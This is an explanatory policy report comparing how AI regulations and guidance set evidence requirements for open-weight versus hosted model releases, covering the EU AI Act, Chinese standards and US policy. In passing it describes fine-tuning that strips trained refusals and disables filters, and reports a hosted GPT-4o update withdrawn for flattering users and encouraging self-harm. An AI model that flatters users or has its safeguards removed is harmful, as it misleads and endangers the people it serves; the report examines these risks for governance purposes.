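# How AI policy treats open-weight and hosted release when it sets evidence requirements

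## Open weights, hosted models and evidence requirements

Developers release artificial intelligence (AI) models in two main ways. They can run a model on machines they control and offer it through an app or a programming interface (API), or they can publish the model for anyone to download. A developer can correct or withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. This difference matters most for models that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, because tests before release can miss such an ability, and how the developer can respond then depends on whether it still controls the model.

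Some governments now set evidence requirements for advanced models, which are rules on what a developer must test, document or show about a model's risks, and by when. One question is whether those rules should demand more before a public download than before a hosted launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that some downloadable models might need more rigorous testing before release, or might merit exemptions from duties such as reporting to regulators.

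### Weights and the forms of release

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer and can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also add harmful abilities or remove the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests.

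Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. Hosted deployment means offering the model through an app or API while the developer keeps the weights. Few models labelled "open source" fit the term. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that open source traditionally means public code, data and methods, and that many "open" AI releases leave out the data or the full code. The weights matter most for risk because they are what a person needs to repurpose the model.

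A model's deployment mode is the form its release takes, and there are more than two. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses that scale and calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy.

Under staged access, a developer gives more users access in steps and looks for misuse and flaws between them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model this way. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then wider access and the API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had completed its safety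 evaluations. A leak can cut this process short, as it did when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI launched a hosted version in 2022.

A licensed copy is a set of weights that the user may hold only on stated terms. Sometimes anyone can download the weights, and only the licence restricts their use. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 on terms that permit self-hosting and fine-tuning but require a separate agreement from high-revenue firms that resell access. A developer can instead restrict the download to approved people. Özcan and colleagues propose verified-access programmes for the most capable models, similar to the UK Biobank's, which shares medical data only with trusted researchers. Contracts are a weak safeguard, though. Meta's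 licence prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway. Solaiman considers gated downloads technically unreliable because researchers share the files with one another, but still counts the gate as a barrier.

### What the developer keeps

A host sees the requests that reach its model. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, ban accounts, tighten filters and, as a last resort, switch the model off. Researchers call this arrangement structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to Shevlane. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that none of these interventions remains once users have downloaded the weights.

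In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI cannot reverse a release this way for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

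| Deployment mode | Monitoring | Patching | Account bans | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted deployment | Direct, through the developer's own servers | Reaches every user at once | Yes | Yes |
| Staged access, while the developer still hosts the model | Direct, over a smaller group | Reaches every user at once | Yes | Yes, and the developer can cancel the next stage |
| Licensed copy for approved users | Only what the licence lets the developer inspect | Users must install the new version | The developer can end the licence but cannot disable the copy | The developer can demand deletion but can rarely verify it |
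| Open-weight release | Indirect signs only, such as altered versions on public sites | Users may ignore the new version | No | The developer can close the download page; existing copies remain |

The host's control is also incomplete. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through an API, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm (trained refusals, filters, account monitoring). Someone could also steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

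### Five points at which deployment mode enters a rule

An evidence requirement can treat open-weight and hosted models differently in who it covers, what triggers it, what the developer must test, how much safeguards count, and what the developer must do after release.

Coverage is the most visible of these. According to ComplexDiscovery, the EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from two of its four core duties. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Open release also makes it harder to decide whom to cover, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's weights on a large scale may itself become a provider under the Act.

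A trigger is usually a threshold, either an amount of computing power or a dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open release because more people can reach and modify the model, so an ability that is tolerable in a hosted product may be intolerable in a download. They also treat a change of deployment mode as a trigger in itself, and say a developer that hosts a model first and publishes the weights later should retest the affected parts instead of relying on the old results. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express a similar idea as a multiplier. They estimate the harm a model would add through a public API, set the multiplier for that release condition at 1, and scale the estimate down for restricted access and potentially up for open weights. The multipliers are their own illustrative guesses, which measured values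 could replace.

The main question about the content of the tests is which version of the model to examine. A host can test the model as customers will use it, with filters in place. An open-weight model will be modified by other people after release, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment must analyse the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Evaluators retrain the model as an attacker might, to drop its refusals and improve at biology or hacking, then measure what it can do. Few developers follow a testing standard suited to open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of their proposed criteria, and most met none.

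Deciding how much credit to give safeguards is harder, because a regulator who takes them all at face value will overrate open models, while one who ignores them will underrate hosted models. A filter that withstands attack is good evidence for a hosted model and almost none for an open one, since anyone who runs the weights can switch it off. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo them. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Results vary, though. Casper and colleagues describe success in limiting biological knowledge, but also a failed attempt on gpt-oss.

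After release, developers may have to monitor their models, report incidents and fix problems. Tse and colleagues adapted an earlier framework for frontier models and found that its measures for mid-level risks relied on customer checks, limits on what passes through the API, and oversight of deployment, none of which an open-weight developer can perform. Rule-makers can excuse the developer, accept substitutes such as monitoring public platforms for altered versions, or shift the requirements to before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leans towards the third option. Whoever runs a copy of the model also takes on some of the work. In *Unlocking the Weights*, guidance from August 2026, the law firm Cooley warns companies that self-hosting makes them responsible for security, usage monitoring and content safeguards.

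### Four kinds of rule

A rule is stricter for open release if it sets a lower threshold or requires extra tests before the weights go public. The framework by Tse and colleagues is stricter in this way, though it is voluntary guidance. A rule is looser for open release if it excuses open-weight developers from something that hosts must do, as the EU exemption does. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models may also be looser, since press reports that Cooley cites suggest it does not apply to open weights.

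A mode-neutral rule sets the same written requirements for open-weight and hosted models. Cooley observes that many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish between the two. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed such a rule in July 2026 when he called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Other rules are worded neutrally but affect hosts and open-weight developers differently. A law might oblige every developer to cut off users who attempt cyberattacks. A host would have to build a system to find them, but an open-weight developer has no accounts to close, so the duty would either lapse or be impossible to meet, depending on how the regulator reads it. Another law might oblige every developer to show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning by outsiders. A host that offers no fine-tuning can answer that outsiders have no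 access to its weights, so nearly all of the burden falls on open release. These two laws push developers in opposite directions, so classifying a rule requires asking which of its duties each developer could carry out.

A single statute can treat open models in more than one way. The EU AI Act sets looser requirements for open models than for other models, but only below its systemic-risk threshold.

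### The case for a higher standard, as a calculation

The argument for requiring more evidence for open release depends on how long a mistake lasts. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, p the chance that the tests missed a danger, h the harm per month if they did, and T the number of months the public stays exposed. The expected harm is p × h × T. Release is worthwhile only if B is larger than that, so p must be below B/(hT).

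Suppose B = 10 and h = 100, in any common unit. If a host discovers the danger and withdraws the model after a month, T = 1 and the limit on p is 10/100, or 10%. An open-weight developer cannot withdraw the model, so if people go on using copies for two years, T = 24 and the limit falls to 10/2,400, or about 0.4%. These numbers are only illustrative.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a rule that can be used to calculate how much more testing this would mean. The rule allows deployment only when the expected cost of a missed danger is no greater than that of a needless delay, so a costlier miss calls for stronger evidence. If B is the cost of delay, a miss costs 10 times as much as delay under hosting and 240 times as much under open release. If evaluators also start with even odds that the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model gives a harmful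 answer to 1 test prompt in 100 while an acceptable one does so for 1 in 200, Kaur's formula requires about 460 independent prompts without a harmful answer for the hosted launch and about 1,090 for the open release. The number of prompts grows by a factor of 2.4 while the exposure grows by a factor of 24, because the evidence from successive clean answers multiplies.

Rarer harms require more test prompts. At 1 harmful answer in 10,000 prompts, the same formula gives about 46,000 prompts for hosting and 110,000 for open release. In the worked examples, Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000. For some rare harms, a fixed list of prompts could therefore be enough to clear a model for hosting but not for open release. A longer list would not help much if evaluators tested only the unmodified model, since attackers will use a modified one.

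The calculation holds B equal, which favours hosting because open weights let outsiders audit a model, run it on private data and compete with its developer. In the example above, a benefit 24 times as large for open release would cancel the whole difference. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a more elaborate model that gives each deployment mode its own stream of benefits, and each of the four release policies it compares comes out best under some set of assumptions. The monthly harm, h, could also differ. If open access doubled it, the limit for open release would halve to about 0.2%.

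Harm from a hosted model can also be permanent. A user who obtains a working exploit from a chatbot keeps it after the service closes, and if someone steals the weights, the provider cannot withdraw the stolen copy. Commey lists compromise of the provider among the lasting losses that hosting can cause. In such cases, shutting down the service after a month does not limit the exposure to that month.

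Conversely, T for an open release may be shorter than the life of the files. It should count only the months in which the release adds marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 of June 2026 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's hosted Opus 4.6 of February 2026. If Anthropic had published the weights of Opus 4.6 at launch, an open model with similar skill at those tasks would still have followed about four months later. With T = 4 the limit is 2.5%, which is a quarter of the limit for the hosted launch and six times the limit for two years.

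## 2019 to 2023: the first release guidance and China's service rules

The earliest advice on releasing language models, all of it voluntary, treated publishing the weights as the step that needed the most evidence. The first binding rules written specifically for generative AI took effect in China in August 2023. They covered services offered to the public and did not mention weights.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

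OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model in four sizes and released them one at a time because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), came out in February. The next two followed in May and August, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

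*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the evidence OpenAI gathered in those nine months. Four partner research groups studied the model. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to generated disinformation, the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether GPT-2's text could still be distinguished from human writing after the model was fine-tuned, an early case of examining a model with changes that outsiders might make.

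OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Its staff found people discussing misuse but no direct cases of it, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminal groups are much harder to observe, so the evidence was strongest for the least dangerous users. The evidence also came from smaller models than the one OpenAI was about to publish. Delaying the release had limited value, because students at Brown University built and published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one.

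OpenAI chose its own partners and timetable. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that outsiders audit a model during its staged release, and that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, could decide who got early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering findings. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that staged release had no standard length, and that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

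In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, rather than releasing them in stages. Within about a week, someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. The leak gave rule-makers a practical reason to ask what a model could do if anyone could use it, even when its developer planned to share it with only a few people. Meta published later versions openly. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese labs at first built their own models on Llama and its architecture.

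### Partnership on AI's guidance of October 2023

In 2023, Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that works with companies, universities and civil society groups, published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, an early attempt to match safety practices to both a model's capability and its form of release. A developer picks a model type and a release type on a website and gets a list drawn from 22 guidelines, which range from internal safety tests to incident reporting.

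Partnership on AI divides models into three types. These are specialised models, such as music generators, a middle group that includes chatbots and image generators, and frontier models, which are significantly more capable than the current state of the art. The four release types are open access, restricted access through an API or hosted service, closed development inside the company, and research release. Partnership on AI advises developers that plan to release in phases to choose their current phase and return to the guidance as their plans progress.

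The guidance says that its demands grow with a model's capability and availability. By that principle, openly released frontier models should face the most guidelines, but the full set of 22 applies to frontier models under restricted access, because PAI did not recommend starting with open release at that level. It advised staged releases and restricted access for frontier models "until adequate safeguards are demonstrated". When the blogger Tim Boucher selected "frontier" and "open access" on the website, he was advised to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" before considering open availability. Boucher took this as a polite way of telling developers not to release frontier models openly.

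PAI's addition for an open frontier release was a waiting period, in which the developer would run the model under restricted access and gather evidence that it could manage the risks. The published overview sets no minimum length for this period and no test for "adequate", so the developer decides both. Some of the evidence would also be a poor guide to the risks of an open release, since months without incident on a hosted service may be due in large part to the host's filters and account bans.

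PAI's advice for less capable models is more concrete about open release. Its list for specialised open models has 10 guidelines. As a minimum, the developer should build in safety features that users cannot easily remove, where the model's purpose calls for them. PAI also recommends testing before release whether further training could undo those features, but does not count this as part of the minimum. For monitoring, the developer can read user comments on forums and code-sharing sites such as GitHub.

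PAI asked for public comments on the 2023 version and then expanded its advice on open models. *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that commenters thought responsibility for safety extended beyond the original developer when models are widely available and easy to adapt. PAI's November 2024 checklists cover frontier models with restricted release, frontier models kept for internal use, and general-purpose models with open release, but not frontier models with open release.

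*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, came out in the same year as the first version of PAI's guidance. It argues that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny. PAI treats restricted access as a stage before open release, while Seger and colleagues accept that a risk assessment might lead developers to keep the weights private. Solaiman focused less on which models to withhold than on making the intermediate stages of release work. After the Stable Diffusion leak, Solaiman concluded that developers using staged release need safety measures and protection against leaks during the process.

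### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Under Article 22, an API counts as a service.

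The main evidence requirement is in Article 17 of the final text. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning it could shape what the public thinks or help to organise people. The April draft had required an assessment from every provider before it offered a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

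Many of the other duties are written for a provider that controls a running service. The provider must sign agreements with registered users, handle complaints, stop illegal output, retrain the model to correct the fault and act against users who break the law. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, but they have no equivalent penalty for weights people have already downloaded.

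Özcan and colleagues describe the Interim Measures as applying to open and closed models alike, which is correct for models offered as a service. A chatbot needs the same assessment whether or not its weights are public. Özcan and colleagues add that the Measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

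In practice the filing is more demanding than Article 17 suggests. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an analysis by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on official documents and spring 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Companies usually begin with a simple algorithm registration. Public-facing generative AI then requires a second filing, in which the company submits its internal test results and creates accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company fine-tunes it and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

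Experts disagreed about whether this process was registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many firms now only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considered it closer to licensing because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots, since officials could keep a model offline. By August 2024 companies had completed filings for 190 models. China Policy, an advisory firm, puts the total at 748 services by the end of 2025. A pass rate can't be calculated from either figure because the government does not publish unsuccessful filings.

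### The tests in TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025

The Measures do not specify what a security assessment should contain. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, did so in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. It applies to service providers, who should submit an assessment report when they file.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion or promoting violence, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A provider writes a bank of questions covering all 31, asks the model at least 1,000 of them and checks the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The provider does this once with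 human reviewers, once with keyword searches and once with text-classification software.

Two more question banks test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. The second bank prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. With the minimum sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the second.

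In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, which took effect that November. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps the pass rates but moves much of the detail into an appendix "for reference".

| Subject | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 (in force November 2025) |
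|---|---|---|
| Bank of content questions | 2,000 questions | 2,000, in the reference appendix |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | At least 90%, in the main text |
| Questions to refuse | Bank of 500; refusal rate at least 95% | Same figures, in the reference appendix |
| Questions to answer | Bank of 500; refusal rate at most 5% | Same figures, in the reference appendix |
| Service built on another company's base model | The base model must be one already filed | No such rule |
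| Model running on a user's device | No specific section | Activation through official channels, a content filter on the device, and security updates |

These tests measure how often a model gives a prohibited answer, so they could not rule out a rare but severe danger. A model that answered 1 question in 100 harmfully would produce about 10 harmful answers in a sample of 1,000, and the standard allows 100. TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

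Both standards define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter placed after the model should not improve its score on the content test. If a lab openly releases the same weights it tested for its chatbot, the results therefore also apply to the downloaded model before anyone modifies it. They are weak evidence of how the model behaves after fine-tuning, and neither standard includes a test for that.

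The 2025 section on devices comes closest to covering weights that users hold themselves. The provider of an on-device service must send security updates when the device is online, keep safety logs and remind users who have not installed major updates. These duties depend on a lasting connection between provider and device, which someone who downloads weights from a public site does not need to maintain.

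### What a Chinese lab owes

Suppose a lab in Shanghai trains a language model and uploads the weights to a public site, but does not run a chatbot or an API. The lab has developed generative AI but has not itself offered the public a service that generates content. On a plain reading of Article 2, it does not have to complete a security assessment, make a filing or build the question banks. The Interim Measures do not state this explicitly. Article 22 covers services provided through programmable interfaces "and other means". A regulator might try to stretch that phrase to cover downloads, although there would still have to be a service.

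China's older rules on "deep synthesis" also leave some doubt about whether they cover open-weight release. According to Bit Wise, these late-2022 regulations, whose subject largely overlaps with generative AI, require registration and a security assessment from service providers and from companies that give them technical support. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for products it sells to businesses. A lab that helped companies run its open model might have to file as technical support, but a lab that only uploaded the weights would be harder to fit into that category.

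If the lab also opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must complete the assessment and filing and let officials test the model before launch. Under TC260-003, three managers sign the report if the lab does the assessment itself. After launch, the lab has to screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The Measures attach these duties to the chatbot and do not require the lab to wait for the filing before it publishes the weights. It could therefore publish the weights immediately and spend the next few months answering officials' objections to a chatbot that runs on the same model.

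Another company that builds a public chatbot on the lab's weights becomes a provider itself. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a commercial guide for companies entering the market, says that a firm is more likely to need a full filing if it deploys an open-source model independently for public use or changes the model's weights. The company that runs the service can also be liable for what users generate. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable in February 2025 after users generated images of Ultraman with adapted versions of an open-source model. The court relied on the fact that the platform had modified the model for particular uses, served end users directly and profited from the results.

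The 2024 standard, TC260-003, also gave a lab that only published weights a commercial reason to file its model, even if no rule required it to. A company building a service on someone else's base model had to choose one that was already on file, so an unfiled open model was of little use to Chinese companies that wanted to launch public chatbots. GB/T 45654-2025 omits this requirement, which weakens the incentive. China Policy reports that CAC enforcement campaigns now extend to open-source communities, where a host can face penalties for failing to verify users' identities or to remove problematic models promptly.

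China still had no general evidence requirement for publishing weights three years after the Measures took effect. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, calls the country's rules for domestically hosted services unusually well developed and says Beijing could stop an open release if it wanted to. One possible reason it has not is that officials already tightly control the platforms where people would spread a model's output. Open models also win Chinese companies customers and goodwill abroad.

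Some Chinese scholars want to close the gap. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe a May 2026 proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Basic open-source technology would need only a filing, while frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Releasing weights would then itself trigger evidence requirements. The proposal had not reached legislation by August 2026, although the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

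### Executive Order 14110

In the United States, by contrast, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The companies had to describe how they protected the training process and the weights from theft, and to share the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

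This rule was mode-neutral. The duty was the same whether a company planned a hosted service or a download, and it began during training, often before the company had to choose. Safeguards did not exempt a model either, because the order's definition of a dangerous "dual-use" model included models that reached users with technical protections in place. But the order did not make release depend on the information it required, so a company with worrying test results could publish the weights after reporting them.

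The order dealt with open weights separately, telling the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights and to recommend policy. This led to the NTIA report of July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that this left developers of open-weight models with voluntary federal guidelines, chiefly the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST, and no enforceable federal framework written for such models.

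## 2021 to 2024: the EU AI Act's open-source exemption and its limit

Unlike Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act treats some open models differently from hosted ones. Its exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. The exemption was a late addition. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included neither the exemption nor any rules for general-purpose models.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

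The proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they can do many tasks and other companies build them into their own products. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, traces how legislators added them. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added a title on general-purpose systems to a draft dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It adopted its position on 6 December.

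The open-source exemption came from the European Parliament, which adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Article 2(5e) of that text exempted "AI components" under free and open-source licences from the regulation, unless they were part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. The article's last sentence excluded foundation models, Parliament's term for what the final Act calls general-purpose models, from the exemption. Publishing a foundation model's weights would therefore not have exempted its developer from any duty.

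In September 2023, Meta asked legislators to delete the sentence. It argued the sentence would discourage companies from releasing foundation models openly, and said these models should face requirements only when they met the Act's test for high risk. Meta also wanted the exemption to cover "similarly permissive" licences that were not strictly open source. Kazeeva sees Meta's approach in the final Act, which exempts open models unless they pose systemic risk. But Meta got only part of what it wanted, because the exemption for general-purpose models covers a few duties rather than the whole regulation, and the final Act omits the wording on similar licences.

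Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force that August, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

### The duties that open release removes

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, except for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. The Act treats the weights that a chatbot runs on as a model rather than a system, and it covers models in a separate chapter. Any exemption for a lab that publishes only weights therefore has to come from that chapter.

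In that chapter, Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, for the Commission's AI Office to request
- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

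Article 53(2) removes the two documentation duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The duties to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary remain. This is because, according to Recital 104, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

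The technical documentation is the closest thing to an evidence requirement for ordinary models, but it is a weak one. Article 53 requires developers to record their tests and the results, but not to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from keeping this documentation for the regulator, though it might have contained little about dangerous abilities anyway.

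Kazeeva argues that even this relief has limited practical value, because a developer must publish most of the same information to qualify. This is largely true of the information meant for other companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that public usage information must cover at least a model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and the technical means of building it into a product. The argument is weaker for the regulator's file, which also covers the testing process, evaluation results, computing power and energy use. An open-weight developer can keep most of these details private.

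A third duty requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who checks their compliance, keeps the documentation for ten years and deals with the AI Office. Article 54(6) removes this duty for open models on the same conditions. Kazeeva calls this exemption a major loophole and links it to lobbying by large US companies, citing a count in which industry accounted for 185 of 277 AI-related meetings with members of the European Parliament in 2023. The count shows that companies had access, but not that they asked for this provision. When a lab in China or the United States publishes an ordinary open model, the exemption may leave the AI Office with nobody in the EU to contact. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, adds that a developer that gives its model away may have no European revenue to lose by ignoring the rules.

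### Systemic-risk models

The exemption exists because open models help research and economic growth, and because publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already provides transparency. The second reason is weaker for the most capable models. Published weights can replace a description of the model, but they do not show a regulator what the model could help an attacker do. Recital 104 says that openness alone is not enough to excuse a systemic-risk model from the Act's duties.

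Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. As amended to July 2026, the Act still includes the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A model below that threshold can also qualify if its capabilities are strong enough.

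Neither route depends on deployment mode, and the Act defines a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Designation could still be slightly harder for open models, because one criterion is the number of registered users, which only a host can count from its accounts. The Commission can use other criteria, including training data size and the model's effect on the market.

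Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. Under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards are not grounds for avoiding the classification, whether they are a host's filters or refusals trained into an open-weight model. Developers may cite these measures later to show that they are reducing the risk.

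The classification brings four further duties under Article 55. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, with possible corrective measures
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

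Article 55 does not mention the form of release, but some of its duties are easier to carry out under one form than another. A host can track incidents more easily than an open-weight developer can. Security is easier for the open-weight developer, because theft stops mattering much once the weights are published, while a host must protect its weights for as long as it keeps them. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, addresses some of these differences.

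### Early notice of open releases

Recital 112 is the closest the Act comes to treating open release as a reason for more caution. According to the recital, early notice is especially important when a developer plans to release a model as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a provider withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

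Recitals explain a law and do not create duties of their own. Article 52 gives every developer the same two weeks to notify the Commission. But under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total training operations before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25. The AI Office could therefore have months to talk to the developer before the weights become public.

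Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for approval or a reply after giving notice before it releases the model. The guidelines say that a notice triggered by computing power should include an estimate of the number of operations and how the developer calculated it. They do not list the planned form of release, the one fact that Recital 112 makes important. The AI Office would have to learn it from the developer in some other way, perhaps through the informal contacts during training that the guidelines encourage.

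A developer might also host a systemic-risk model first and publish the weights six months later. The guidelines treat it as the same model throughout its life, so publishing the weights would not by itself require a new notice. But they call for thorough risk assessments before key decisions. Publishing the weights is surely such a decision, although the guidelines, unlike the framework by Tse and colleagues, do not name it.

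### One developer, three releases

Suppose a company in Canada releases three language models in the EU in 2026. It trains two of them with 4 × 10^24 operations each, publishes the weights of one and offers the other only through a paid API. It trains the third with 3 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights. Both open models have licences that let anyone use, change and share them for free, and the company publishes their architecture and usage information. Neither of the smaller models is as capable as the most advanced models, and the Commission has not designated either as posing systemic risk.

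| Duty | Open model, 4 × 10^24 | Hosted model, 4 × 10^24 | Open model, 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No, but it must publish usage information to qualify | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
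| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes, within two weeks |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The company has fewer duties for the smaller open model than for the smaller hosted one, but the difference is limited to documentation and appointing a representative. These provisions do not require it to test either smaller model for dangerous abilities. Every entry in the last column would stay the same if the company hosted the largest model instead of publishing it. The text is therefore looser for open release below the systemic-risk threshold and treats open and hosted release the same above it. It does not require more evidence before a download than before a hosted launch at either level.

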